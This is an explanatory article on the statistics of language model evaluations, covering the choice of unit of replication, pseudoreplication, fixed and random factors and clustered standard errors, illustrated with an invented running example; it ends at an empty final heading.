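# Choosing the unit of replication in language model evaluations: models, prompts or seeds

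## What counts as a replicate in a language model evaluation

A language model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Testers give the model a set of tasks, score its answers and report an average, usually the percentage correct. Many use a benchmark, which is a set of test questions with a fixed scoring method. Any single answer may be a fluke, so testers repeat the measurement, and careful testers add an error bar to show how far chance could have moved the average. The width of the error bar depends on the number of independent repetitions, or replicates, in the average.

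In a drug trial, the replicate is usually the patient. A language model evaluation repeats several things at once, such as models, prompts and seeds, and testers have to decide which to count as replicates. The one they choose is the unit of replication, and the number of independent repetitions of it is the sample size they use to compute the uncertainty. The choice can make an error bar several times wider or narrower for the same set of model answers.

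### What an evaluation repeats

An invented study will serve as the running example. Researchers want to know whether adding an instruction to the prompt, such as a request to check the answer before giving it, makes language models more accurate. They test 4 models on 200 questions, with the rest of the prompt phrased in 3 ways. They put every question to every model in every phrasing 5 times with the instruction and 5 times without it. That gives 24,000 answers, or 12,000 pairs of answers with and without the instruction. On average, accuracy is 4 percentage points higher with the instruction. The sample size could be 12,000 pairs, 200 questions, 3 phrasings or 4 models, depending on what one takes the researchers to have sampled.

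A question is one test item, and few people are interested in the particular items in a benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes a 200-item coding benchmark as one draw from the space of all coding problems and notes that another draw would rank the models somewhat differently.

A wording is one way of phrasing or formatting the instructions around the questions. Asking for a multiple-choice letter instead of a free answer, or reordering the worked examples in the prompt, can change how models rank. According to the same chapter, this happens even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word.

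At higher temperatures the model picks its words partly at random, so the same input can produce a different answer each time. Each repeated answer is a run, and the number that starts the random process is the sampling seed. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the variation between runs as usually minimal for items scored right or wrong, and larger for essays, summaries and code. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured this variation on one open-ended task, thinking up uses for plastic bottles, and found that differences between repeated answers from one model to one prompt accounted for between 10.56% and 33.70% of the total variance. Some of that may come from changes on the provider's side, such as server load, which the study could not separate from sampling randomness.

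Training also involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the data. Retraining from the same recipe with a new training seed gives a new model, which may perform a little differently. The running example has no retrained copies, so the effects of chance in each model's training count as part of the difference between models. Finally, an evaluation repeats the model itself. Some evaluations also use several human or automatic judges, but the running example scores answers against a key.

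### Standard errors, intervals and power

The standard deviation measures how far individual values typically lie from their average, and its square is the variance. If researchers repeated a study many times with fresh draws, the average would vary slightly from one repeat to the next. The standard deviation of those averages is the standard error. For n independent values, the standard error equals the standard deviation of the values divided by the square root of n, so quadrupling the number of values halves it.

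A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. Over many repeated studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) asked GPT-4, a long-superseded OpenAI model, how often the word "mango" appeared in a random list of ten words. It was right in 89.0% of 500 trials, and the textbook formula, 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 500), gives a margin of 2.74 percentage points either way.

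Researchers often then run a significance test, which yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, they call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%. A significant result when there is no real effect is a false alarm, or type I error. A test can also miss a real effect, and its power is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size.

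All of this arithmetic assumes that the n values are independent. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives a limiting case in which they are not. AIME25, a mathematics benchmark, has only 30 problems, so some testers run it ten times. If they do so at temperature 0 and every run produces the same answers, the reruns add no information. But a tester who compares two models and counts each rerun as new data can make any small difference between them as statistically significant as they like by adding more reruns.

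Most repeated answers are between identical and independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, corrects for this with the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Here n is the average number of measurements per group (per question, in *GYROval*) and ρ is the correlation between measurements in the same group. The design effect is the factor by which the variance is underestimated when all answers are treated as independent. If each of 30 problems is run ten times with identical results, ρ is 1 and the factor is 10, so the 300 answers are equivalent to 30 independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and they are equivalent to about 107.

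### Hurlbert's leaf bags

Ecologists have also had to work out what counts as a replicate. In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, Hurlbert (1984) imagined a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different speeds at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres in a lake. The researcher fills sixteen nylon bags with leaves and sinks eight together at one spot 1 metre down and eight at one spot 10 metres down. After a month, a significance test finds a difference. The test is sound, but it supports only the conclusion that the two spots differ. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much, and adding bags at the same spots couldn't rule that out, because the study would still have only one location per depth.

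Hurlbert named the mistake pseudoreplication, which means testing for an effect with an "error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The variation among bags at one spot is suitable for testing a claim about that spot, but not a claim about depth.

More samples of the wrong kind make false alarms more likely. In another of Hurlbert's examples, a field has 52 beetles per square metre in one half and 50 in the other, and a researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that does not affect beetles. The chance of a false alarm is 6% with 3 samples from each half and 16% with 30. It approaches 100% as more samples are added, because the test becomes more likely to detect the difference that already existed between the halves. If the researcher had instead sprayed small plots chosen at random across the whole field, the rate would have stayed at 5% however many plots there were.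 Adding true replicates does not change the false-alarm rate, which gives a useful check on any proposed unit.

Hurlbert reviewed 156 papers reporting 176 field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 48 of the experiments, or 27%. Among the 101 experiments that used inferential statistics, the share was 48%. He described the sample as representative but not random. A second survey, by students in a course on experimental design, included laboratory work and found a lower share, 26% of 191 reports that used inferential statistics. The error was most common where replication is hardest, occurring in half of the experiments on small mammals but only 10% of those on freshwater plankton.

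Hurlbert accepted experiments with one lake per treatment, which are sometimes the only option, but he objected to adding a significance test, which gives them a rigour they haven't earned. He thought repeated measurements were useful because they make the estimate for each unit more precise, and he advised averaging them and entering one number per unit into the test. Koehnle and Schank argued in 2009 that the idea of pseudoreplication rests on a misunderstanding of statistical independence. Hurlbert (2010) replied in *Pseudoreplication capstone* with a list of twelve errors in their commentary. Their dispute over the term does not affect the arithmetic in the beetle example.

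Repeated samples are easy to mistake for independent replicates in language model research, because another thousand answers are easy to generate. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, lists as a threat to such research the practice of collecting 1,000 completions from one model and analysing them as 1,000 independent participants. The completions are repeated samples from a single model, so the confidence intervals are far too narrow.

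### Clark's nouns and verbs

Psychology had the same problem with its test materials. In 1973 Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy and illustrated it with a thought experiment by Coleman, which Ball and colleagues retell. In it, people handle nouns and verbs equally well, but one experimenter believes that nouns are easier. He picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests them on a group of volunteers. The nouns happen to be easy ones, and the result is significant. Another experimenter believes the opposite, draws different words, and gets a significant result the other way. Each could repeat his result with new volunteers as long as he kept the same words. Neither has learned anything about nouns and verbs in general, because their statistical tests accounted for chance differences between samples of volunteers but not between samples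 of words.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this type and found that tests that account for random variation among only the people or only the words can, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten times the intended rate or more. Brain imaging studies had the same problem decades later. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, yet many routinely make the equivalent comparison with the pictures or words they present.

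In a language model evaluation, questions and their wordings play the role that words play in Clark's argument. When Ball and colleagues put the mango list before the question instead of after it, GPT-4's accuracy on ten-word lists rose from 89.0% to 96.6%, well outside the 2.74-point margin of error. On twenty-word lists it rose from 48.2% to 76.2%. The margin accounted only for random variation in which lists were drawn, so it was only a lower bound on the uncertainty in the broader claim that GPT-4 can count at a certain rate.

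The fallacy still occurs. Mirzadeh and colleagues built the GSM-Symbolic benchmark from 100 school mathematics problems, writing 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. They reported that 25 models did consistently worse on the variants, and took this as a sign that the models lack genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of those models and treated the 100 problems, each with its variants, as the sample. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change. The other 12 may still have been affected, since 100 problems may be too few to reveal a modest drop. But the agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all tested on the same 100 problems, and an unlucky set would lower all their scores.

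### Fixed and random factors, crossed and nested designs

In statistics, a factor is anything a study varies, and its levels are the values it takes. A factor is fixed if the claim covers only the levels tested, and random if those levels represent a larger population that the claim also covers. The same factor can therefore be fixed in one study and random in another. If a company is choosing between two models, the model is a fixed factor. If researchers test 4 models and claim that an instruction helps language models in general, the model is a random factor with a sample size of 4.

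*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats questions, wordings and runs as random and the model and temperature as fixed. Averaging over more questions, wordings or runs reduces the error that each contributes. Collecting more data with the same design does not reduce the error from the fixed choices, and the paper recommends trying other choices and reporting how much the result changes.

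Factors can also be crossed or nested. In a crossed design, every level of one factor meets every level of the other. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), for example, seven models each score every call in the same collection. In a nested design, each level of one factor belongs to a single level of another, as the 50 variants in GSM-Symbolic each belong to one original problem. In the running example, models, questions and wordings are crossed, and each set of 5 runs is nested in one combination of the three. Crossing matters because one odd question in the sample affects the results of all 4 models, and one odd model affects the results on all 200 questions.

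A variance component is the part of the variation that comes from one factor or combination of factors. The simplest case has two components. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the total variance of a score into data variance, which comes from drawing questions of different difficulty, and prediction variance, which comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs.

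### The variance of the running example

The running example needs four components, and they describe the effect of the instruction, not the accuracy itself. Since every question appears both with and without the instruction, its difficulty largely cancels out. What remains is that the instruction helps more on some questions than on others, and likewise for models and wordings. Each of the 12,000 differences is then a sum:

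difference = average effect + model deviation + wording deviation + question deviation + run noise

All the figures are invented. The standard deviation of the effect is 4 points across models, 2 across wordings and 20 across questions. Run noise is much larger, at 50 points, because each answer scores either 0 or 100, so a single difference can only be −100, 0 or 100.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (points) | Variance (squared points) | Number in the study | Contribution to the variance of the mean effect |
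|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16/4 = 4.00 |
| Wordings | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4/3 = 1.33 |
| Questions | 20 | 400 | 200 | 400/200 = 2.00 |
| Runs | 50 | 2,500 | 12,000 | 2,500/12,000 = 0.21 |

Independent variances add, so the variance of the mean effect is

16/4 + 4/3 + 400/200 + 2500/12000 = 7.54 squared points.

Each divisor is the number of separate draws from that source. A model that responds unusually well to the instruction has the same deviation in all 3,000 of its differences, so the average contains only 4 independent model deviations, and the model variance of 16 is divided by 4. Likewise, the wording variance is divided by 3. Questions vary far more than models do, but there are 200 of them, so their term is half the size of the model term. Run noise has the largest standard deviation in the table but makes the smallest contribution, because only run noise is drawn afresh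 for every difference.

For simplicity, the formula leaves out interactions. An interaction is an effect of a particular combination, such as an instruction that helps one model on geometry questions and another on algebra. Real evaluations have interactions, and each would add its own term to the formula.

The standard error is the square root of 7.54, or 2.75 points, which gives a 95% interval from −1.4 to 9.4 that includes zero. The interval should be even wider, because the multiplier of 1.96 is too small when one of the samples has only 4 members. If the true gain were 4 points, a study of this design would have about 31% power. If the researchers had treated all 12,000 differences as independent, they would have computed a standard error of 0.49 points and an interval from 3.0 to 5.0 from the same answers.

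## Matching the unit to the claim

The running example ended with two standard errors for the same answers, 2.75 points and 0.49 points. The standard error of 0.49 fits no sensible claim, because it would be correct only if each of the 12,000 pairs had a new model, a new wording and a new question. A claim about language models in general needs the standard error of 2.75, but that is too large if the researchers only want to know whether the instruction helps the 4 models they use themselves.

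### Four claims about the same gain

The average gain is 4 points whatever the claim, but the claim determines which terms of the variance formula count as uncertainty. The sum includes only the terms for random factors. It leaves out the terms for fixed factors because the deviations of their tested levels are part of what the researchers set out to measure. The table adds the random factors one at a time.

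| Random factors | Variance of the mean gain | Standard error (points) | Gain in standard errors | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.21 | 0.46 | 8.8 | These 4 models gain on these 200 questions in these 3 wordings |
| Runs, questions | 2.21 | 1.49 | 2.7 | These 4 models gain on questions like these, in these 3 wordings |
| Runs, questions, wordings | 3.54 | 1.88 | 2.1 | These 4 models gain on questions like these, in wordings like these |
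| Runs, questions, wordings, models | 7.54 | 2.75 | 1.5 | Models like these gain on questions like these, in wordings like these |

When only runs are treated as random, luck in the sampled answers is the only threat to the result, and a gain of 8.8 standard errors practically rules it out. Anyone who repeated the study with the same models, questions and wordings would find a gain again. For someone who will give the same 4 models other questions from the same source, the relevant figure is 2.7 standard errors. It falls to 2.1 if they will also phrase the rest of the prompt differently, and to 1.5 if they will use a different model.

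Even the broadest claim is about an average gain, and the gain has a standard deviation of 4 points across models. If the true average were 4 points and the gains were normally distributed, about one model in six would do worse with the instruction.

Any combination of the factors can be treated as random. Someone interested in many models but only one benchmark, with its questions and prompts, would treat models and runs as random and the rest as fixed. The standard error is then 2.05 points, and the gain is just under 2 standard errors.

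The usual threshold of 1.96 is too low for these figures when a random factor has few levels. It assumes that the variance components are known, but the researchers would have to estimate the wording component from 3 wordings and the model component from 4 models. The t distribution, which is wider than the normal curve, allows for this. Its width depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the variance estimate. Three wordings give 2 degrees of freedom and four models give 3. Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard way to combine such numbers, gives the running example about 10 degrees of freedom with wordings random and about 8 with models random as well, if the estimated components match the true ones. The thresholds rise to about 2.2 and 2.3. With wordings random, the gain of 2.1 standard errors then just misses significance, with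 an interval from −0.2 to 8.2 points. With models random as well, the interval runs from −2.3 to 10.3.

Many published error bars support only the narrowest claim. Solomon Messing writes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the benchmarks MLE-bench and PaperBench report the error across reruns. In its system cards, he adds, OpenAI resamples attempts at the same problems and warns that the intervals may be too narrow. The intervals on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 command-line tasks, also reflect only variation across reruns. They separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. Messing recomputed them, treating the tasks and the harness (the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions) as random factors too. The new intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

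### From the claim to the unit

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes an imaginary brain imaging paper with two possible titles. The first lists six words, including "chair" and "run", and reports that a brain region responds more strongly to three of them than to the other three. The second reports a stronger response to nouns than to verbs. The data are identical, but the second title treats the six words as a sample of nouns and verbs. Most researchers would choose it because they aren't interested in "chair" in particular.

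The same reasoning gives a procedure for any evaluation:

1. Write the claim in one sentence, as it would appear in the title or abstract.
2. List everything that could change while the claim should still hold.
3. Treat each item on that list as a random factor, and count how many independent levels of it the study contains.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) recommends deciding before the experiment what the unit of analysis is and how far the results should generalise across models, versions and dates. Researchers who choose the unit afterwards can see which one gives the result they hoped for.

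*How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, says that stimuli need a random factor of their own because they represent others the researcher could have shown, but that two measurements of the same experience don't need one. In a language model evaluation, the questions are the stimuli, and five runs of one question are repeated measurements.

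Other factors, such as the number of solved examples in the prompt, change what the evaluation measures. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) propose averaging over a factor only if the reported result does not name its level and the levels are interchangeable. Otherwise, they propose reporting each level separately. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, they found that Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but Qwen2-1.5B led by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging these results gives Qwen2-1.5B a 6.4-point lead and hides the reversal. They found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them. They recommend reporting levels separately in doubtful cases, because doing so loses only some statistical power if the levels agree.

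Averaging over a factor, such as prompt wording, doesn't by itself extend a claim to levels that weren't tested. Li and Ni average over 16 combinations of instruction wording and answer order, but they hold those 16 fixed when computing their intervals, and they state that their guarantee against false claims does not cover unseen prompts.

The claim "model A scores 71% on this benchmark" specifies the model and the questions, and if the benchmark also prescribes a prompt, only the runs can vary. But a commercial model's name may not identify a single version. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that companies often update commercial models under the same name. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June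 2023 versions. A claim about a commercial model therefore needs a version and a date. Without them, the version is another thing that may vary.

For the claim "A beats B on questions of this kind", the questions are random as well, while A and B stay fixed, so testing a third model would add no evidence about these two. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) takes this approach to compare six models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Prompt wording can also stay fixed if the company using the result has settled on one prompt, but it has to be treated as random if the company's customers write their own.

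The claim "asking for a check makes language models more accurate" should hold across models, questions, wordings and runs, so all four factors are treated as random, and the gain is 1.5 standard errors. The claim should also hold across different ways of asking for a check, but the researchers used only one. Their 3 wordings vary the rest of the prompt. With a single phrasing of the request, they cannot estimate how much the gain depends on it, so they cannot include that variation in the error bar. They should test several phrasings or quote the one they used as part of the claim.

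A claim that one training method beats another is about the methods, and each trained model is only one result of its method. Retraining with a different seed would give a different model, so the seed is a random factor and the unit of replication is the trained model. A team that trains one model with each method and tests both on 10,000 questions has the same problem as Hurlbert's researcher with the leaf bags, who had many measurements but only one spot at each depth. The team can show that the two models differ, but not that the methods do. If the claim is also meant to cover other base models or other training data, those are random factors too.

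### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A claim about a model's performance can cover only the questions in a benchmark or extend to similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

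To see how they differ, let p be the probability that a model answers a given question correctly on one run. Benchmark accuracy is the average of p over the n questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is the average of p over the whole population of similar questions. If each question gets K runs, the ordinary average score estimates both, but with different variances:

variance for benchmark accuracy = average of p(1 − p) / (nK)

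variance for generalized accuracy = variance of p across questions / n + average of p(1 − p) / (nK)

More runs can shrink the variance for benchmark accuracy towards zero. They don't reduce the part of the variance for generalized accuracy that comes from differences between questions, which only more questions can reduce. The common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, illustrates the overly wide intervals with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

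The announcement also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose that two of the models in the running example, A and B, differ by 2 points without the instruction. Suppose also that the gap between them has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions and 50 points across runs, the same figures as for the effect of the instruction. Each model has answered each of the 200 questions 15 times, which gives 3,000 pairs. With the 3 wordings fixed, the standard errors are

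benchmark accuracy: √(2500/3000) = 0.91 points

generalized accuracy: √(400/200 + 2500/3000) = 1.68 points

The gap between A and B is 2.2 standard errors for benchmark accuracy and 1.2 for generalized accuracy. A is better than B on these 200 questions, but its lead may be due to the selection of questions. Rerunning the benchmark could not settle this, because even with unlimited runs, the standard error for generalized accuracy would stay above 1.41 points and the gap would never exceed 1.4 standard errors.

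NIST lets evaluators choose between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy and asks only that they state their choice. Benchmark accuracy is the right quantity for checking whether a published score is reproducible, or whether an update has made a model worse on a fixed test. Someone choosing a model for work that does not consist of benchmark questions needs generalized accuracy.

### Questions or benchmarks as the unit

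Researchers who use several benchmarks also have to choose whether their claim extends to more questions from the same benchmarks or to other benchmarks. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests both versions of a claim on the same data.

One study tested a router, a program that decides for each question whether a model should answer at once, answer normally or reason step by step. It decides based on how uncertain the model is over the first 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of a normal answer. Reasoning takes time and money, so a router that used it only where it helps would be valuable. The study compared the router with reasoning on every question, using 23,061 questions from 15 benchmarks.

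One analysis used the question as the unit. It drew 23,061 questions with replacement from the pool, recomputed the difference in accuracy, and repeated this 1,000 times, a method called the bootstrap. The other analysis used the benchmark as the unit. It computed one difference per benchmark, averaged the 15 differences, and compared that average with 10,000 others, each computed after randomly flipping the signs of the differences.

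The table gives three of their comparisons. When the idealised router chooses a longer method, it also generates an immediate answer and uses the answer key to pick between the two, so nobody could deploy it.

| Comparison with reasoning on every question | Questions as the unit, pooled | Benchmarks as the unit, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, router | −1.32 points, p = 0.001 | −0.88 points, p = 0.13 |
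| Llama-3.1-8B, idealised router | +1.93 points, p = 0.001 | +2.63 points, p = 0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B, router | −3.94 points, p = 0.001 | −4.01 points, p < 0.001 |

For Llama-3.2-3B, the router is significantly less accurate when the unit is the question, but not significantly different when the unit is the benchmark. The two analyses also weight the benchmarks differently. Pooling the questions gives larger benchmarks more weight, while averaging the 15 differences weights every benchmark equally. The shift from −1.32 to −0.88 is entirely due to this weighting, because the choice of unit does not change an average. The p-value rises because of some combination of the smaller estimate and the different unit, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects. The ratio of the p-values is not a measure of the change either, because every bootstrap p-value in the paper's table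 is 0.001, about the smallest that 1,000 resamples can give, and the true values may be far lower.

The comparison for Llama-3.1-8B separates the two changes better. With equal weights the gain grows from 1.93 to 2.63 points, but it is no longer significant. Most of the lost significance must come from the change of unit, because the estimate did not shrink and any extra noise from giving small benchmarks more influence is too small to explain the loss. The smallest benchmark has about 450 questions. By a rough calculation, if all 15 were that small and the two methods' scores on a question were unrelated, the standard error of the equally weighted gain with questions as the unit would be at most 0.86 points. Both assumptions overstate the noise, and the gain would still be 3 standard errors. With benchmarks as the unit, the gain is less certain because the idealised router helps much more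 on some benchmarks than on others, and 15 benchmarks are too few to rule out that the average gain over similar benchmarks is zero.

Switching to the larger unit does not always remove significance. For Qwen3-4B, the two weightings give almost the same loss, and that loss is consistent enough across benchmarks to be significant with a sample of 15.

Xia and colleagues report both analyses and do not treat their conclusions as interchangeable. The analysis over benchmarks is better suited to a router meant for new tasks. With only 15 benchmarks, the loss of 0.88 points on Llama-3.2-3B is not statistically distinguishable from no loss (p = 0.13), but this does not show that the router matches full reasoning on that model.

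### Whether models are a sample

Few researchers object to treating questions as a sample, but they disagree about whether to treat models the same way. Messing treats models as fixed, arguing that evaluators usually choose judge models (models that grade other models' answers) deliberately and generally do not seek to generalise to a population of models.

The opposing argument is that researchers' written claims determine which factors count as random. In *The generalizability crisis*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni observed that researchers in his field routinely treat the people in a study as a random sample but rarely do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend to generalise over them. This can greatly inflate the rate of false positives, and the resulting sweeping conclusions have little connection to the statistics behind them. By the same reasoning,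 researchers who test 4 models and write that an instruction helps "language models" have made models a random factor, however they specified them in the analysis.

Selection with intent is the weaker of Messing's two reasons. Benchmark designers also select questions with intent, often after discarding those that are too easy or ambiguous, yet Messing treats questions as random because he wants a result that covers the questions someone might have drawn. How researchers pick the levels of a factor affects how well those levels represent a population, but it doesn't determine whether the claim is about a population.

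His other reason is sound when it describes the claim correctly. A company that grades every answer with the same three judges doesn't need its results to hold for other judges. Messing's own intervals still include variance for generalising to new judges. He acknowledges that they are too wide for a fixed panel, covering the true value 99% to 100% of the time instead of 95%.

Some claims about language models need only one model. Michaelov and colleagues distinguish an existence proof, which shows that something is possible, from broader inferences about models. If one model solves a puzzle, that is enough to show that language models can solve it. A claim about what language models tend to do needs evidence from several models. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of an anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number pulls later estimates towards it, that appears in GPT-4 but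 not in Claude or LLaMA. Thousands more answers from GPT-4 would not have revealed this difference.

An error bar can omit relevant variation between models even when the software treats models as random. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how memory of a conversation affects six models' errors about where information came from. The main analysis treats the six models as fixed, and a second treats them as a sample from a broader population. In the second, the effect of memory on one type of error is still almost 11 standard errors. But that analysis lets the models differ only in their overall error rate and assumes that memory has the same effect on all of them. The standard error therefore leaves out how much the effect of memory varies between models, which is the variation that matters for a general claim about memory. In the running example, this would be like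 calling models random but leaving out their term of 4.00.

Statisticians also use random effects for purposes unrelated to sampling. *DEPART* (2026) compares 7 models in 54 languages on about 18 benchmarks. It treats the hundreds of resulting combinations as random because separate estimates would be unstable, and a random effect pulls the estimates for poorly measured combinations towards zero. The word "random" in a methods section therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the claim extends to other models.

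A more serious objection is that the tested models are a convenience sample. Researchers choose models that are popular, affordable or easy to run, and no statistical method can make these a random sample of all language models. The objection is correct, and it limits what a random-effects interval means. The interval accounts for the chance variation in which models were drawn from a population of similar ones, but not for the bias from never considering other models. Treating models as fixed does not remove that bias. If the claim is still about models in general, it also assumes that the between-model variance is zero, which the data usually contradict. Psychologists who study student volunteers face the same choice. They treat the volunteers as a sample and argue separately about whether students resemble other people.

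The journal printed 38 commentaries with Yarkoni's article, and some of their objections apply more strongly to models than to people. One was that random effects suit random variation, while study conditions often differ systematically. Models certainly differ systematically. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that statistical methods built for human abilities tend to recover model size instead of a distinct ability. If an instruction helps small models and does nothing for large ones, the average gain over 4 models mainly reflects how many small ones the researchers happened to include. They would do better to estimate how the gain changes with size and treat only the remaining differences between models as random.

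Another reply to Yarkoni was that nobody can define the universe of possible tests that a study is supposed to sample from. The population of language models is also hard to define, since it might include every modified copy uploaded by a hobbyist, or count each model in proportion to its users. But researchers can state a narrower population, such as general-purpose chat models released in a given year and above a given size, and readers can then judge whether the tested models represent it. A claim about "language models" with no stated population is harder to test, however the analysis treats models.

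Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a study of them could include nearly the whole population. The finite population correction from sampling theory accounts for this by multiplying the model term by 1 − m/M when a study tests m of the M models in the population. If the 4 models in the running example were drawn from a population of 5, their term would fall from 4.00 to 0.80 and the gain would be 1.9 standard errors. If they were the whole population, the term would be zero and the gain would be 2.1 standard errors, the same as with models fixed. This is a strong reason to treat models as fixed when the claim is about the current frontier.

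A claim about a particular model becomes less useful over time, though. Michaelov and colleagues note that both versions of GPT-3.5 in the prime-number test are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. By the time a paper appears, many readers want to know about models that did not exist during the study.

Researchers cannot sample future models, so a random-effects interval based on current models applies to future ones only if they vary in the same way around the same average. No calculation can establish that they will. Medical researchers make a similar assumption about future patients, but language models change much faster than human biology. Still, if the gain from an instruction already differs widely among current models, researchers have little reason to expect the next model to show the average gain. They can also compare older and newer releases to see whether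 the gain is shrinking, or repeat the test when new models appear. Some of Yarkoni's commentators argued that generality comes from a theory of why an effect occurs, not from observing it in more settings. This argument is somewhat persuasive for future models. For example, if checking helps because models make slips that they can recognise on a second reading, researchers can predict that the gain will disappear once models stop making those slips, which they could not predict from an average over any number of models.

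## Questions and prompt wordings as the unit

In language model research, the word "prompt" can mean either a question or the wording around it. A study of "1,000 prompts" could therefore contain 1,000 questions in a single wording or 10 questions in 100 wordings, and the two designs support different claims.

### One model's score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a population of similar questions, so the benchmark score estimates average accuracy over that population. The standard error of the score is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, where n is the number of questions, because the mean of n independent scores has 1/n the variance of a single score.

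Suppose model A from the previous section scores 71% on the 200 questions without the instruction. Each question's score is the average of 15 answers, and these scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error is 30/√200 = 2.12 points, and the 95% interval runs from 66.8% to 75.2%.

When each question has one answer, marked right or wrong, the formula becomes √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers. For model A it would give 3.21 points, which is too large because averaging 15 answers has removed most of the run noise from each question's score. Miller found a similar error in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which used the right-or-wrong formula even for benchmarks that give partial credit.

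### Two models on the same questions

Suppose that model B scores 69%, and that its question scores also have a standard deviation of 30 points. If A and B had answered different sets of 200 questions, the variances of their averages would add, and the standard error of the 2-point gap would be √(2.12² + 2.12²) = 3.00 points. But they answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for A is usually hard for B. Subtracting B's score from A's on each question removes the shared difficulty, and the 200 differences become the sample. The paired standard error is

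√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' question scores. If r is 0.685, the result is 1.68 points, the figure that the previous section obtained from the spread of the differences. Without pairing, each model would have to answer about 635 questions to measure the gap as precisely.

Pairing requires no extra evaluation runs, but it does require both models' scores on each question, or at least the correlation between them, which Miller encourages developers to publish. When the two models have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, his formula halves the variance. In his illustration of this case, he reports a reduction of only a third, apparently an arithmetic slip. He then uses that figure to calculate that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, whereas the formula gives 727.

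### Questions that share a passage

Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get all of them wrong. The scores are then no longer independent, and the variance of their sum includes a covariance for every pair of questions about the same passage. Miller's clustered standard error adds these covariances. It is easiest to compute in this form:

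clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over passages of (total deviation in the passage)²)

A question's deviation is its score minus the average score over all questions. When comparing two models, it is the difference between their scores on that question minus the average difference. If the deviations for questions about the same passage are unrelated, they partly cancel when added together, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. If they always rise and fall together, each passage counts as one observation.

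Suppose the 200 questions come from 40 passages with 5 questions each, and the differences between A and B on questions from the same passage have a correlation of 0.2. Each difference has a variance of 20² + 50²/15 = 567 squared points, so the sum of 5 independent differences would have a variance of 2,833. The correlation multiplies this by the design effect, 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8, which gives 5,100. The clustered standard error is then √(40 × 5,100)/200 = 2.26 points, compared with 1.68 if we ignore the passages.

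The same correlation would also weaken the main result of the running example. The question term would rise from 2.00 to 3.60, and the standard error for a claim about the 4 models in the 3 wordings would rise from 1.49 to 1.95 points. The gain from the instruction would then be 2.05 standard errors instead of 2.7, barely above the threshold of 2.02 for 40 passages. For a claim about models in general, the standard error would rise only from 2.75 to 3.02, because the small number of models already accounts for most of that error.

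### What clustering changes in practice

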